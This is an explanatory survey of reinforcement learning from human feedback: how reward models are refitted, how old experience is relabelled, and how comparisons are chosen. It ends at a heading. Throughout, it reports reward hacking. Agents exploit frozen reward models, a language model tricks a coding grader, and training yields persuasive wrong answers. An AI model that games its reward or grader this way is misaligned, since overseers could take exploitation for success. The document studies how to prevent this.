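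The new agent, trained on the finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the first agent in any game, although it never had to deal with the model's early mistakes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed. With online feedback, the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking in any game.

Ibarz and colleagues suggest that imprecise timing created some of the loopholes. With clips of 25 steps, the model learned only roughly when a reward was due. If the model predicts a reward just before the player picks up a key, an agent can hover beside the key and keep collecting the predicted reward.

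The new agents may also have failed because they started as beginners. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the test on a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons the same but trained the first agent for longer between them, up to 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million. The first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model ran worse. Most of the clips in the longer run showed good running, so the reward model had learned little about how a beginner learns to run well. Judgements of an expert's behaviour can therefore be of little help in training a beginner.

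In a smaller task, McKinney and colleagues found that reward models overestimated the rewards in a room the first agent rarely entered. Averaging five models solved the problem, because their errors partly cancelled out. In the example with 100 unfamiliar behaviours, averaging five models with independent errors would lower the highest prediction from about 2.5 to 1.1. But models that learn from the same judgements tend to share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

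The frozen-model experiment shows that a reward model that worked for one agent may fail for another. It doesn't show that the first agent would have collapsed if its own reward model had stopped learning near the end of training. The evidence is also thin, with three runs per setup, mostly with synthetic trainers, and a plot of the collapse from one run per game. The researchers could recognise the collapse because they knew the game score. In a task without a score, a designer would see only the predicted reward going up and could mistake that for success.

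### How new judgements close a loophole

Ibarz and colleagues trained in cycles. The agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the trainer compared randomly chosen clips from that play, and the model learned from the comparisons. The agent recomputed the rewards of its stored experience with the newest model, so corrections applied to old experience too. Over 500 cycles, the trainer gave an average of 12.6 new comparisons per cycle.

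If the agent exploits a loophole a fraction $p$ of the time, the probability that exactly one clip in a random pair shows the exploit is $2p(1-p)$.

| Share of time spent on the exploit | Pairs that set it against other behaviour | Such comparisons per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 32% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The trainer is unlikely to see an exploit while it is rare, so the correction arrives only after the agent has started using it often. This fits the temporary drops in game score that Ibarz and colleagues saw even with online feedback. The predicted reward rose during these drops, which happened especially when some of the trainer's answers were wrong. When people gave the judgements, new answers came only about every 12 cycles, so an exploit could continue for 1.2 million steps before anyone rejected it.

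If the agent only exploits the loophole, both clips show the exploit and the trainer has nothing better to prefer, so some clips have to come from another source. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare the agent's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be simply a set of hand-written rules. Their method starts from a reward a person has written and learns a correction to it. When the trainer disagrees with the written reward, the method mostly lowers the reward of the rejected behaviour and leaves that of the preferred behaviour unchanged, on the assumption that written rewards tend to be too high. On tasks known for reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though these also came from a synthetic trainer.

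### Keeping the agent near its starting point

The argument for online feedback assumes that training takes the agent far from judged behaviour. A designer can limit this by charging the agent for moving away. In language models, the agent's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is often

$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over the agent's answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that has become 1,000 times likelier than it was at the start loses 0.35. An exploit therefore pays only if the model overrates it by more than the penalty takes away.

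The penalty would have been useless to Christiano and colleagues, because their agents started out acting at random. It makes sense for a language model, which can already write reasonable answers before this training begins.

A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model trained on coding tasks with a grader it could trick. Without a penalty, the model tricked the grader in 49.8% of cases when given the same kind of instructions as in training. A strong KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting behaviour, suppressed the tricking. But the model's accuracy also stayed within 3 percentage points of where it had started, so the judgements stayed up to date mainly because the model had barely changed.

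### Whether a better reward model stays reliable

Current reward models usually start from large language models that already contain a great deal of knowledge, so they may work better on behaviour that nobody has judged. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, give the best evidence for this. They built a judge on a language model of about 27 billion parameters, which estimated how likely each maths answer was to be correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze the judge and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

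After 100 training steps, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard maths test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it was trained on the answer key. The judge's probabilities stayed fairly accurate throughout, and the researchers saw no reward hacking. When they trained only on problems the smaller model mostly got wrong, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The smaller model still improved by 1.9 points.

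This case favours a frozen judge because training was short, the judge was about 16 times the size of the agent, and each answer was either right or wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps to write counselling replies and short stories, which are more a matter of taste. Their reward models had learned from human preferences and were then frozen. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on a frozen reward model, with a penalty that kept it close to real videos.

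| Task | Predicted reward | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Kept rising | Benchmark score fell from 3.69 at its best to 3.37 |
| Short stories | Kept rising | Benchmark score fell from 58.9 at its best to 54.8 |
| Video | Rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps | Amount of motion fell from 68 to 28 |

By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most of the others open the same way. This wasn't the only problem, because the predicted reward still rose as the benchmark score fell when Baldo and colleagues had the model score each reply together with the earlier ones in the conversation.

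The video generator went wrong faster without the penalty. Its videos began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. It could calculate directly which small changes would raise the predicted reward, whereas a language model has to try out answers and see how they score. How quickly a frozen reward model becomes useless therefore depends on both how good the model is and how well the agent can search for the model's errors.

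### Making old judgements go further

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the reward model up to date without new judgements. They weighted each old comparison by how the likelihood of its two answers had changed, multiplying the two ratios together. If the current policy is three times as likely as before to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison counts 1.5 times as much. In a toy task with a very small reward model, this let the agent reach a nearly ideal policy in three rounds.

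Reweighting also seemed to work for language models. In a summarisation task scored by a larger reward model instead of people, summaries beat the reference ones 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting.

But the reweighting may explain only part of the gain. To keep training stable, the researchers flattened the weights so much that a comparison whose answers had become 1,000 times more likely counted less than 1% more. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the agent close to its latest policy instead of its first. In a separate test with one run per setup, the KL change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding two rounds of reweighting brought it to 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from letting the agent move further from its first policy.

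Reweighting also can't supply missing judgements. If none of the old answers involves the exploit, the reward model can't learn from them that the exploit is bad, however they are weighted.

### Whether new judgements are enough

Fresh judgements help, but they don't always solve the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a synthetic trainer to judge a small language model's latest answers in each of four rounds. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after the third and some reward hacking remained. Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model from its original version each round worked best. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a reward model, partly because their answers had become too similar for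 further training to change them much. Correcting the reward model late can therefore leave the agent's behaviour uncorrected.

Patching the known exploits once isn't enough either. Baldo and colleagues started with about 30,000 comparisons, added about 15,000 aimed at the exploits they had found, and fitted a new reward model. It was about as accurate as the old one on a test set, but a language model trained on it found mostly new exploits. As in the example with 100 unfamiliar behaviours, removing one overestimate can lead the agent to the next.

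Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of recent answers and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. The final counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the story score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. This supports giving feedback during training, although an AI gave the feedback and AI judges scored the counselling benchmark.

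Refitting can also fail if nothing ties the reward model to good examples. Su and colleagues refitted their video reward model several times for every update of the generator. In one run without extra safeguards, the amount of motion still fell from 90 at step 300 to 19 at step 750. When they also pulled the generator towards real videos that people had preferred, and stopped rewarding it for scoring higher than those videos, motion was still 87 at step 600. The reward model learned to rank the new videos below the preferred real ones without any person judging the new videos, so the experiment tests refitting more than human feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

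### Faults the trainer cannot see

New judgements can only correct a fault that the trainer notices. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because people can't see those forces in a video. If the goal had included limiting force, a trainer watching the clips would have had little evidence of how much force the robot was using.

Trainers can also reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, the people who trained agents for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward models sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose and get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished the player's deaths, although the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. These people gave feedback throughout training, so it was never out of date.

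With language models, the fault may be a wrong answer that sounds right. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which training on human preferences opened a gap between how well a model seemed to perform and how well it did perform. Suppose a trainer prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 60% of the time. The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards then gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 higher than the correct one. More comparisons from the same trainer only make the estimate of that difference more precise. To reverse that difference, the trainer needs some way to check the answers.

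## Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Each time new judgements correct the reward model, the agent's task changes while the agent is still learning it. For example, a robot that patrols a building might spend 20,000 steps learning to patrol quickly. If the reward model is then refit to comparisons in which the trainer preferred quiet patrols, some of what the robot has learned is now wrong. How much it must relearn depends on how the reward changed and on whether its program still uses rewards and estimates from before the change.

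### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Suppose the reward model gives the robot 1 for each step of fast patrolling and 0.8 for each step of quiet patrolling. If a refit changes these rewards to 10 and 8, or to 101 and 100.8, fast patrolling is still the better choice. A much smaller change, to 0.7 and 0.8, makes quiet patrolling the better choice.

Adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if the agent can't make the task longer or shorter. The dog with the biscuits could change the task's length, so the zero point decided whether it went indoors. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, so each run looked like one endless game. They did this so that the endings wouldn't reveal information about the task, but it also makes adding a constant to the reward harmless.

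Even a change in reward that leaves the best behavior the same can disrupt learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and an agent that learns values has to relearn them all. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the agent's corrections to its estimates 10 times as large.

Reward normalisation removes most of these changes. The program takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predicted rewards over a set of reference clips, and gives the agent

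$$r_{\text{agent}} = s\,\frac{\hat r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. If the predictions for three reference steps are 1, 2 and 3 before a refit and 12, 14 and 16 after it, the agent receives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both times (with $s = 1$). If the refit reverses the predictions to 3, 2 and 1, the agent's rewards reverse as well, as they should. Christiano and colleagues set $s$ to 1 for robot tasks and 0.05 for Atari games.

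Normalisation can also change the reward when the predictions stay the same. Suppose half the reference clips show good behaviour with a predicted reward of 1, and half show bad behaviour with a predicted reward of 0. After normalisation, the agent gets +1 for good behaviour and −1 for bad. Once the agent has improved and 90% of the clips are good, good behaviour earns only +0.33 and bad behaviour −3. The value of always behaving well drops from 100 to 33. Ibarz and colleagues limited this effect by recalculating the normalisation only once every 100,000 steps.

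A designer can also measure how much a refit has changed the task. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2022 for measuring the distance between two reward functions. The method puts both functions into a standard form that excludes extra rewards that cancel out around loops, rescales the functions, and measures the remaining difference. The original version can mislead because it may count differences on physically impossible moves. A later version counts only differences on roughly feasible moves.

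### Why early systems discarded old experience

An on-policy method learns from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it. An off-policy method also learns from a replay buffer, which includes the behaviour of earlier policies. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods that adjust the policy directly because they expected the reward to change. After the reward model is refit, the agent's next batch of experience contains only rewards from the new model.

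Even with on-policy learning, earlier reward models still affect the agent. In the method Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, each five-step stretch of play is judged partly by value estimates the agent learned under those earlier models. The agent may also have become almost certain about one action, in which case it rarely tries the others and may never discover that their rewards have risen. For the robot tasks, the researchers therefore added a small bonus for acting less predictably. For Atari, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the agent started learning, because a policy based on an untrained reward model might be impossible to undo.

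The main drawback of on-policy learning is that it needs a lot of experience. The Atari agent collected 80 steps per update, five from each of 16 copies of the game, and used them once. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, an off-policy method that learns the value of each action. Their agent trained on 32 stored steps for every four it played, so it used each step about eight times on average. Slow learning also means the trainer has to supervise a longer training run.

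Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those from the earlier on-policy system. Both sets of agents trained for 50 million steps without demonstrations.

| Game | On-policy, 5,500 comparisons | Off-policy, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

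Neither method was better overall. The on-policy agent's score of 0 in Enduro probably has little to do with changing rewards, because the agent rarely overtook a car by random exploration. The comparison shows that an off-policy agent can learn from a changing reward if its program deals with the old rewards in the buffer.

### What old rewards do to the agent's estimates

A replay buffer might hold ten copies of the same experience, nine with an old reward of 1 and one with the new reward of 0. An agent that minimises squared error on these copies will estimate the reward as their average, 0.9, when it should be 0. If it makes the same error at every later step and the discount factor is 0.99, the error in the estimated value grows to 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90.

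These proportions are realistic. Ibarz and colleagues used a buffer of 1 million steps and refitted the reward model every 100,000 steps. If they had stored each reward when the agent first received it, about 90% of the rewards in the buffer would have come from earlier models, even just before the next refit.

Old rewards can also make the agent prefer the worse action. Suppose a refit lowers the reward for one action from 1 to 0 and raises the reward for another from 0 to 0.5. If 90% of the rewards the agent learns from are old, it estimates 0.9 for the first action and 0.05 for the second, so it keeps choosing the first.

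A program can relabel old experience with up-to-date rewards in two ways. The Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues stored no rewards in its buffer and computed them with the newest reward model whenever it drew a batch. A program can instead relabel the whole buffer once after each refit, which takes fewer predictions if the agent reuses its experience heavily. For example, if an agent draws 1,024 stored steps at every step and refits are 20,000 steps apart, computing rewards for each batch takes about 20 million predictions between refits, while relabelling a buffer of 500,000 steps takes 500,000.

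### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combines relabelling the whole buffer with a period of exploration before the trainer gives any judgements.

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explores without a trainer. Its reward is the logarithm of the distance from its current state to one of the nearest states in the buffer, so it earns more in unfamiliar places.
2. The trainer compares pairs of clips, and three neural networks fit a reward model to the answers. The program keeps each network's output between −1 and 1.
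3. The program relabels every step in the buffer with the new reward model.
4. The agent learns from the buffer with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.
5. In the walking and running tasks, the program returns to step 2 every 20,000 steps until the trainer has used up a fixed budget of comparisons.

Exploration gives the trainer something to judge. An agent that acts at random early in training produces clips in which little happens, so the reward model learns very little from a comparison between two of them.

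Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a synthetic trainer on a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged walker and running "cheetah". With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the system of Christiano and colleagues with PPO, a newer on-policy method, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons the rebuilt system didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks for a robot arm, with 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons.

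To test relabelling separately, the researchers trained the four-legged walker with and without it, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved the learning curves significantly, and adding the exploration period improved them further. This is good evidence that old rewards harm learning, though only on one task. The test doesn't show how much of PEBBLE's lead over PPO came from relabelling, because the two systems also differed in exploration and in how they chose clips. When the researchers gave PPO the same exploration period, it also improved on both walkers.

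Muslimani and Taylor found a similar effect in a method that starts with a buffer of poor behaviour, all labelled with a reward of 0. The two-legged walker learned better when the program relabelled this behaviour after each refit than when it kept the zeros.

PEBBLE performs worse with fewer comparisons. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured PEBBLE's true reward throughout training as a fraction of the reward SAC received when trained on the true reward.

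| Task | 500 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 |

An agent that learns slowly scores badly on this measure even if it eventually catches up, so agents trained with 500 comparisons may still have performed well by the end.

The researchers also used PEBBLE with human feedback. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. In another test, an agent trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. An agent trained on 200 human comparisons learned to walk on both.

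### Correct rewards, outdated values

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards immediately, but the agent's value estimates adjust gradually. Suppose every step used to earn 1, so every state had a value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. After a refit, every step earns 0. The agent updates each value to the new reward plus 0.99 times the old value of the next state, so the first round lowers the values only to 99. It takes 69 rounds to halve the error and 459 to bring it below 1.

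Most programs are slower still, because they calculate these updates from a delayed copy of the value estimates, which makes learning more stable. In PEBBLE, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current estimates at every second update. Even if the agent fits each update perfectly, an error that is the same in every state shrinks each time by a factor of only

$$1 - 0.005\,(1 - 0.99) = 0.99995.$$

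With one update per step, the copy moves 10,000 times between refits, and 61% of the error remains when the reward changes again.

This error doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it raises the value of every action equally. Errors that differ between actions usually disappear faster. If the reward for one action was wrong and the values of the states after it are right, the estimate is correct as soon as the agent has relearned that action. Changes to distant rewards take longer to learn, because the correction has to spread back through the states in between. Normalisation therefore helps most where learning is slowest, because keeping the average reward at zero prevents much of the error that all states share.

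PEBBLE's fixed budget of comparisons may also have given its value estimates time to catch up with the reward. For the two-legged walker, the trainer made 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 1,400 ran out after ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps, and the reward model did not change after that.

A designer could also give the value estimates extra updates after each refit. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning (2021)* does this for a similar problem, in which a program repeatedly updates a model of the agent's surroundings. The program updates the values between changes to the model while holding the policy fixed. With a learned reward, the extra updates would take more computation but no more of the trainer's time.

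*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL (2025)* gives an upper limit on the error in value estimates when the reward changes. One term in the limit is proportional to $\Delta^{2/3}/\alpha$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the reward over a stretch of training and $\alpha$ is the step size for updating the value estimates. Making the total change eight times smaller makes this term four times smaller. A larger $\alpha$ also reduces it, but increases another term. A third term grows when the policy changes quickly compared with the value estimates, which is a reason to slow the policy down after a refit. The result is not specific to rewards learned from people.

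Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, calculated values in a way that avoids most of the delay. The agent first learns where its behaviour leads, without any reward. Suppose that, from its current position, the patrolling robot will spend on average 30 steps in the lobby, 50 in the corridor and 20 at the charger, with later steps discounted. If each step in the lobby earns a reward of 1 and the other places earn nothing, the current position is worth 30. If a refit moves that reward to the charger, the position is immediately worth 20.

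The visit counts hold for only one policy, and a new reward usually requires a new policy. Yang and colleagues therefore learned a family of policies in advance and used comparisons to select one. The agents learned from fixed recordings, so the experiments don't test how well the method would work if the reward model were refitted during training.

### How often to refit

Refitting the reward model too often may lead the agent to optimise for noise in the trainer's answers. Suppose a trainer has no real preference between two kinds of behaviour and answers at random. The fitted rewards will typically differ by about 0.6 after 10 comparisons and by about 0.17 after 140, though the true difference is zero. Keeping the old comparisons reduces the noise, since ten new answers make little difference to a model fitted to 1,000. But the old comparisons help less when the agent starts doing something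 new, because few or none of them are about the new behaviour.

If the reward model refits too seldom, the agent has longer to find and exploit its errors. Successful systems have used very different intervals.

| System | Steps between refits | New comparisons per refit |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | No fixed interval: fitting runs continuously | Whatever has arrived |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 100,000 | About 13 on average |
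| PEBBLE, walking and running | 20,000 | 20 to 140 |
| PEBBLE, robot arm | 2,400 or 4,800 | 64 or 128 |

The number of updates between refits matters more than the number of steps, because each update can move the agent towards an error in the learned reward. The Atari agent of Ibarz and colleagues updated once every four steps, or 25,000 times in the 100,000 steps between refits. PEBBLE's walking agents would have updated 20,000 times in 20,000 steps if they updated once per step, so the two systems differ much less in updates than in steps. Comparing these systems doesn't show which interval is best, because their tasks and algorithms also differed.

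The interval can change during training. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons quickly at first and then more slowly. In the Atari games, the rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. This gave the agent a reasonable reward early on and smaller changes to it later, but left fewer new judgements to correct an exploit that appeared late.

Improving the reward model's fit can matter more than refitting it more often. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, kept PEBBLE's refitting schedule but also used the reward model's own predictions as labels for pairs of clips when its confidence was at least 99%. They also trained it on shortened versions of the clips. On one robot-arm task with a few hundred comparisons from a synthetic trainer, the success rate rose from about 50% to about 100%.

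### Making each change smaller

Another approach is to limit how far a refit can move the reward. *Residual Reward Models (2025)* adds a learned correction to a fixed reward that the designer already has:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a).$$

Only the correction $r'$ changes when new comparisons arrive. If the designer also keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2, no refit can change any reward by more than 0.4. The agent then has a usable reward from the start, but a correction that small can't repair a fixed reward that is badly wrong.

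Without such a reward, a designer can still make the first changes in the learned reward smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how Verma and Kambhampati first train the reward model to give almost the same reward to everything. Otherwise, an untrained network gives some behaviour a higher reward by accident, and the agent starts to learn it.

Averaging successive reward models also smooths changes in the reward. If three models give an action a reward of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average falls only to 0.75. That protects the agent if the fourth model is wrong, but if the trainer has just rejected an exploit, the average continues to reward it. Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of combining reward models from successive rounds of training a language model. Averaging the models' predictions and averaging their parameters gave mostly similar results. Averaging parameters takes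 less computation because the program runs only one model. Combining models helped more when the models were larger.

Metcalf and colleagues made the reward model steadier by training part of its network to predict what would happen next, using every step in the buffer, as well as learning from comparisons. When comparisons were scarce, the predicted rewards varied less from one refit to the next. With 50 comparisons, one version of the method raised PEBBLE's score from 0.21 to 0.66 on the two-legged walker, from 0.38 to 0.65 on the four-legged walker and from 0.35 to 0.63 on the cheetah. The same version failed completely on the robot-arm tasks, where successive states looked so alike that the network learned to represent them all the same way. The gains may also have come from more accurate rewards, since the experiment didn't separate accuracy from steadiness.

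### Whether the movement itself does the harm

Christiano and colleagues found that training on a learned reward tended to be "less stable and higher variance" than training on the true one, although average performance was similar. Errors in the learned reward could cause this instability even if the reward never changed.

Ibarz and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. Their frozen reward models did not make learning significantly easier in any game, so they called joint training "not intrinsically problematic". Their test has a similar weakness, because freezing the model stops the reward from changing but also removes the trainer's corrections. A changing reward could slow the agent down while the corrections help it by about the same amount. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest harm from joint training.

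The evidence is clearer for some specific causes of instability. Lee and colleagues found that keeping old rewards in the buffer made learning worse. Ibarz and colleagues found that training became unstable when the policy and the reward model shared part of their networks, or when the researchers copied parts of the policy's network into the reward model. Designers can avoid both problems while still refitting the reward model.

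To isolate the effect of a changing reward, researchers could train one group of agents on a known reward and add a random change to it at each refit, with the changes averaging zero. A second group would train on the same reward without the changes. Neither group would have a trainer to correct it, so any difference in performance would come from the changes. Repeating the experiment with different intervals between changes would also show how often researchers can safely refit a reward model.

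## Choosing what to show the person and when

Refitting a reward model helps only if the new judgements add useful information. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, each agent played 50 million steps, enough for 2 million clips, but the trainer saw at most 13,600 of them. The program therefore has to choose which clips to show, how many, and at what point in training.

### The ideal question

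Ideally, the program would ask whatever improves the agent most. This improvement is the expected value of information. For a pair of clips $q$ and possible answers $y$, it is

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(\pi_{q,y}) - V(\pi).$$

Here $\pi_{q,y}$ is the policy the agent would learn if the reward model were refitted to answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy it would learn without asking, and $V$ is a policy's expected return by the trainer's standard.

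Suppose a cleaning robot mops in rows, which is worth 5. Mopping in spirals has a 40% chance of being worth 8 and a 60% chance of being worth 0. Spirals are worth only 3.2 on average, so without asking, the robot keeps to rows. If it first asks the person how good spirals are, it can choose the better pattern and expect 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, so the question is worth 1.2. Asking which of two ways of knocking over the bucket is worse would be worth nothing, even though the reward model may be completely uncertain about the answer, because the robot should do neither.

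Lee and colleagues note that nobody can compute this value in practice, because it depends on everything the agent might do after learning from the answer. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons per game and considered ten pairs of clips for every pair they showed. An exact calculation would mean training a separate agent for each of the two possible answers to every pair considered, or about 110,000 agents. One Atari run took them about a day, so this would take about 300 years on one machine.

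### Three cheaper rules

Uniform choice picks clips at random. Disagreement fits several reward models, called an ensemble, to the same judgements and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Entropy picks the pairs for which the trainer's preference is hardest to predict. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first clip, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5.

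| Pair of clips | Predictions of three models | Standard deviation | Entropy of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 bit |
| Two equally good clips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| One clip clearly better | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits |

Entropy can waste a question on two clips that really are equally good. Disagreement avoids this, but the program has to train several models.

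Choosing clips by model disagreement or by entropy has not reliably beaten choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three models, which made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that disagreement did no better than random choice and slowed down refitting, so they went back to picking clips at random. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both rules beat random choice on the four-legged walker, but not on the two-legged walker or the cheetah. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed brought only a modest gain.

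One likely reason is that uncertainty about the reward often doesn't matter to the agent, as with the bucket. *OPRIDE* (2026) therefore picks comparisons for what they reveal about the best policy, using disagreement between estimates of value instead of estimates of reward. It learns from fixed recordings, so it doesn't have to account for an agent that changes between questions.

Another problem is that the most uncertain pairs may all show the same behavior. If 20 pairs all show the same unfamiliar jump, the last few answers add little. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose a batch of comparisons that are informative together, and prove guarantees for the agent's losses during training and for its final policy. Several people can then answer the comparisons in a batch at the same time.

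The length of the clips may matter more than which ones the trainer sees, as *LEMUR* concluded for a fixed number of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time to judge grew roughly in line with length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way.

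### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the program can also waste a question by asking about behaviour the agent no longer shows. The answer makes the reward model more accurate overall, but not in the situations the agent now meets.

In one experiment, an agent trained with PEBBLE had to cross a square from one corner to the other, learning its reward from only eight comparisons. When the program chose clips uniformly at random or by disagreement among reward models, most came from places the current policy seldom visited. The agent learned faster when the program picked recent clips.

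The person can easily be shown more old clips than new ones. In the larger experiments, PEBBLE drew its pairs of clips from the last 100 attempts at the task. If it had picked them uniformly, both clips in a pair would have come from the latest ten attempts only about 1% of the time.

Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, makes two main changes.

1. It picks clips at random from only the most recent attempts, usually the last ten.
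2. It uses hybrid replay, in which half of each training batch comes from those recent attempts and half from the whole replay buffer.

If the buffer holds 200 attempts, the latest ten supply 5% of a batch with ordinary replay and 52.5% with hybrid replay. The agent's value estimates therefore improve fastest where the reward model has just improved. Once the comparisons run out, QPA returns to ordinary replay.

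A formula gives some support for this approach. If the learned reward is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average over the agent's current state distribution, and the value estimates add an error of $\alpha$, the average error in value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 3. Reward errors in places the agent never visits don't count. But the formula applies to evaluating the current policy. To find a better policy, the agent also needs reasonable rewards for actions it rarely takes.

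The experiments compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, giving each method the same number of comparisons from a synthetic trainer. The last column shows results for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
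| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walker, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On the two-legged walker, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. Other gains are less certain, because each figure averages only five runs. For the four-legged walker, the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods, larger than the difference between them. QPA also cuts each judged pair into 20 shorter pairs for the reward model to learn from, so its gains in the table may not come only from the choice of clips. In a separate test on three walking and running tasks, the researchers changed only which clips PEBBLE showed, and its performance improved considerably. QPA also beat PEBBLE in a small test with 100 human comparisons on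 the cheetah.

Hu and colleagues suggest that misalignment explains why choosing clips by disagreement had often failed to beat choosing them at random. This is plausible for PEBBLE, but not for the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues, who drew their clips only from the latest 100,000 steps. On-policy systems such as that of Christiano and colleagues also avoid the problem, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

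### When recent clips are not enough

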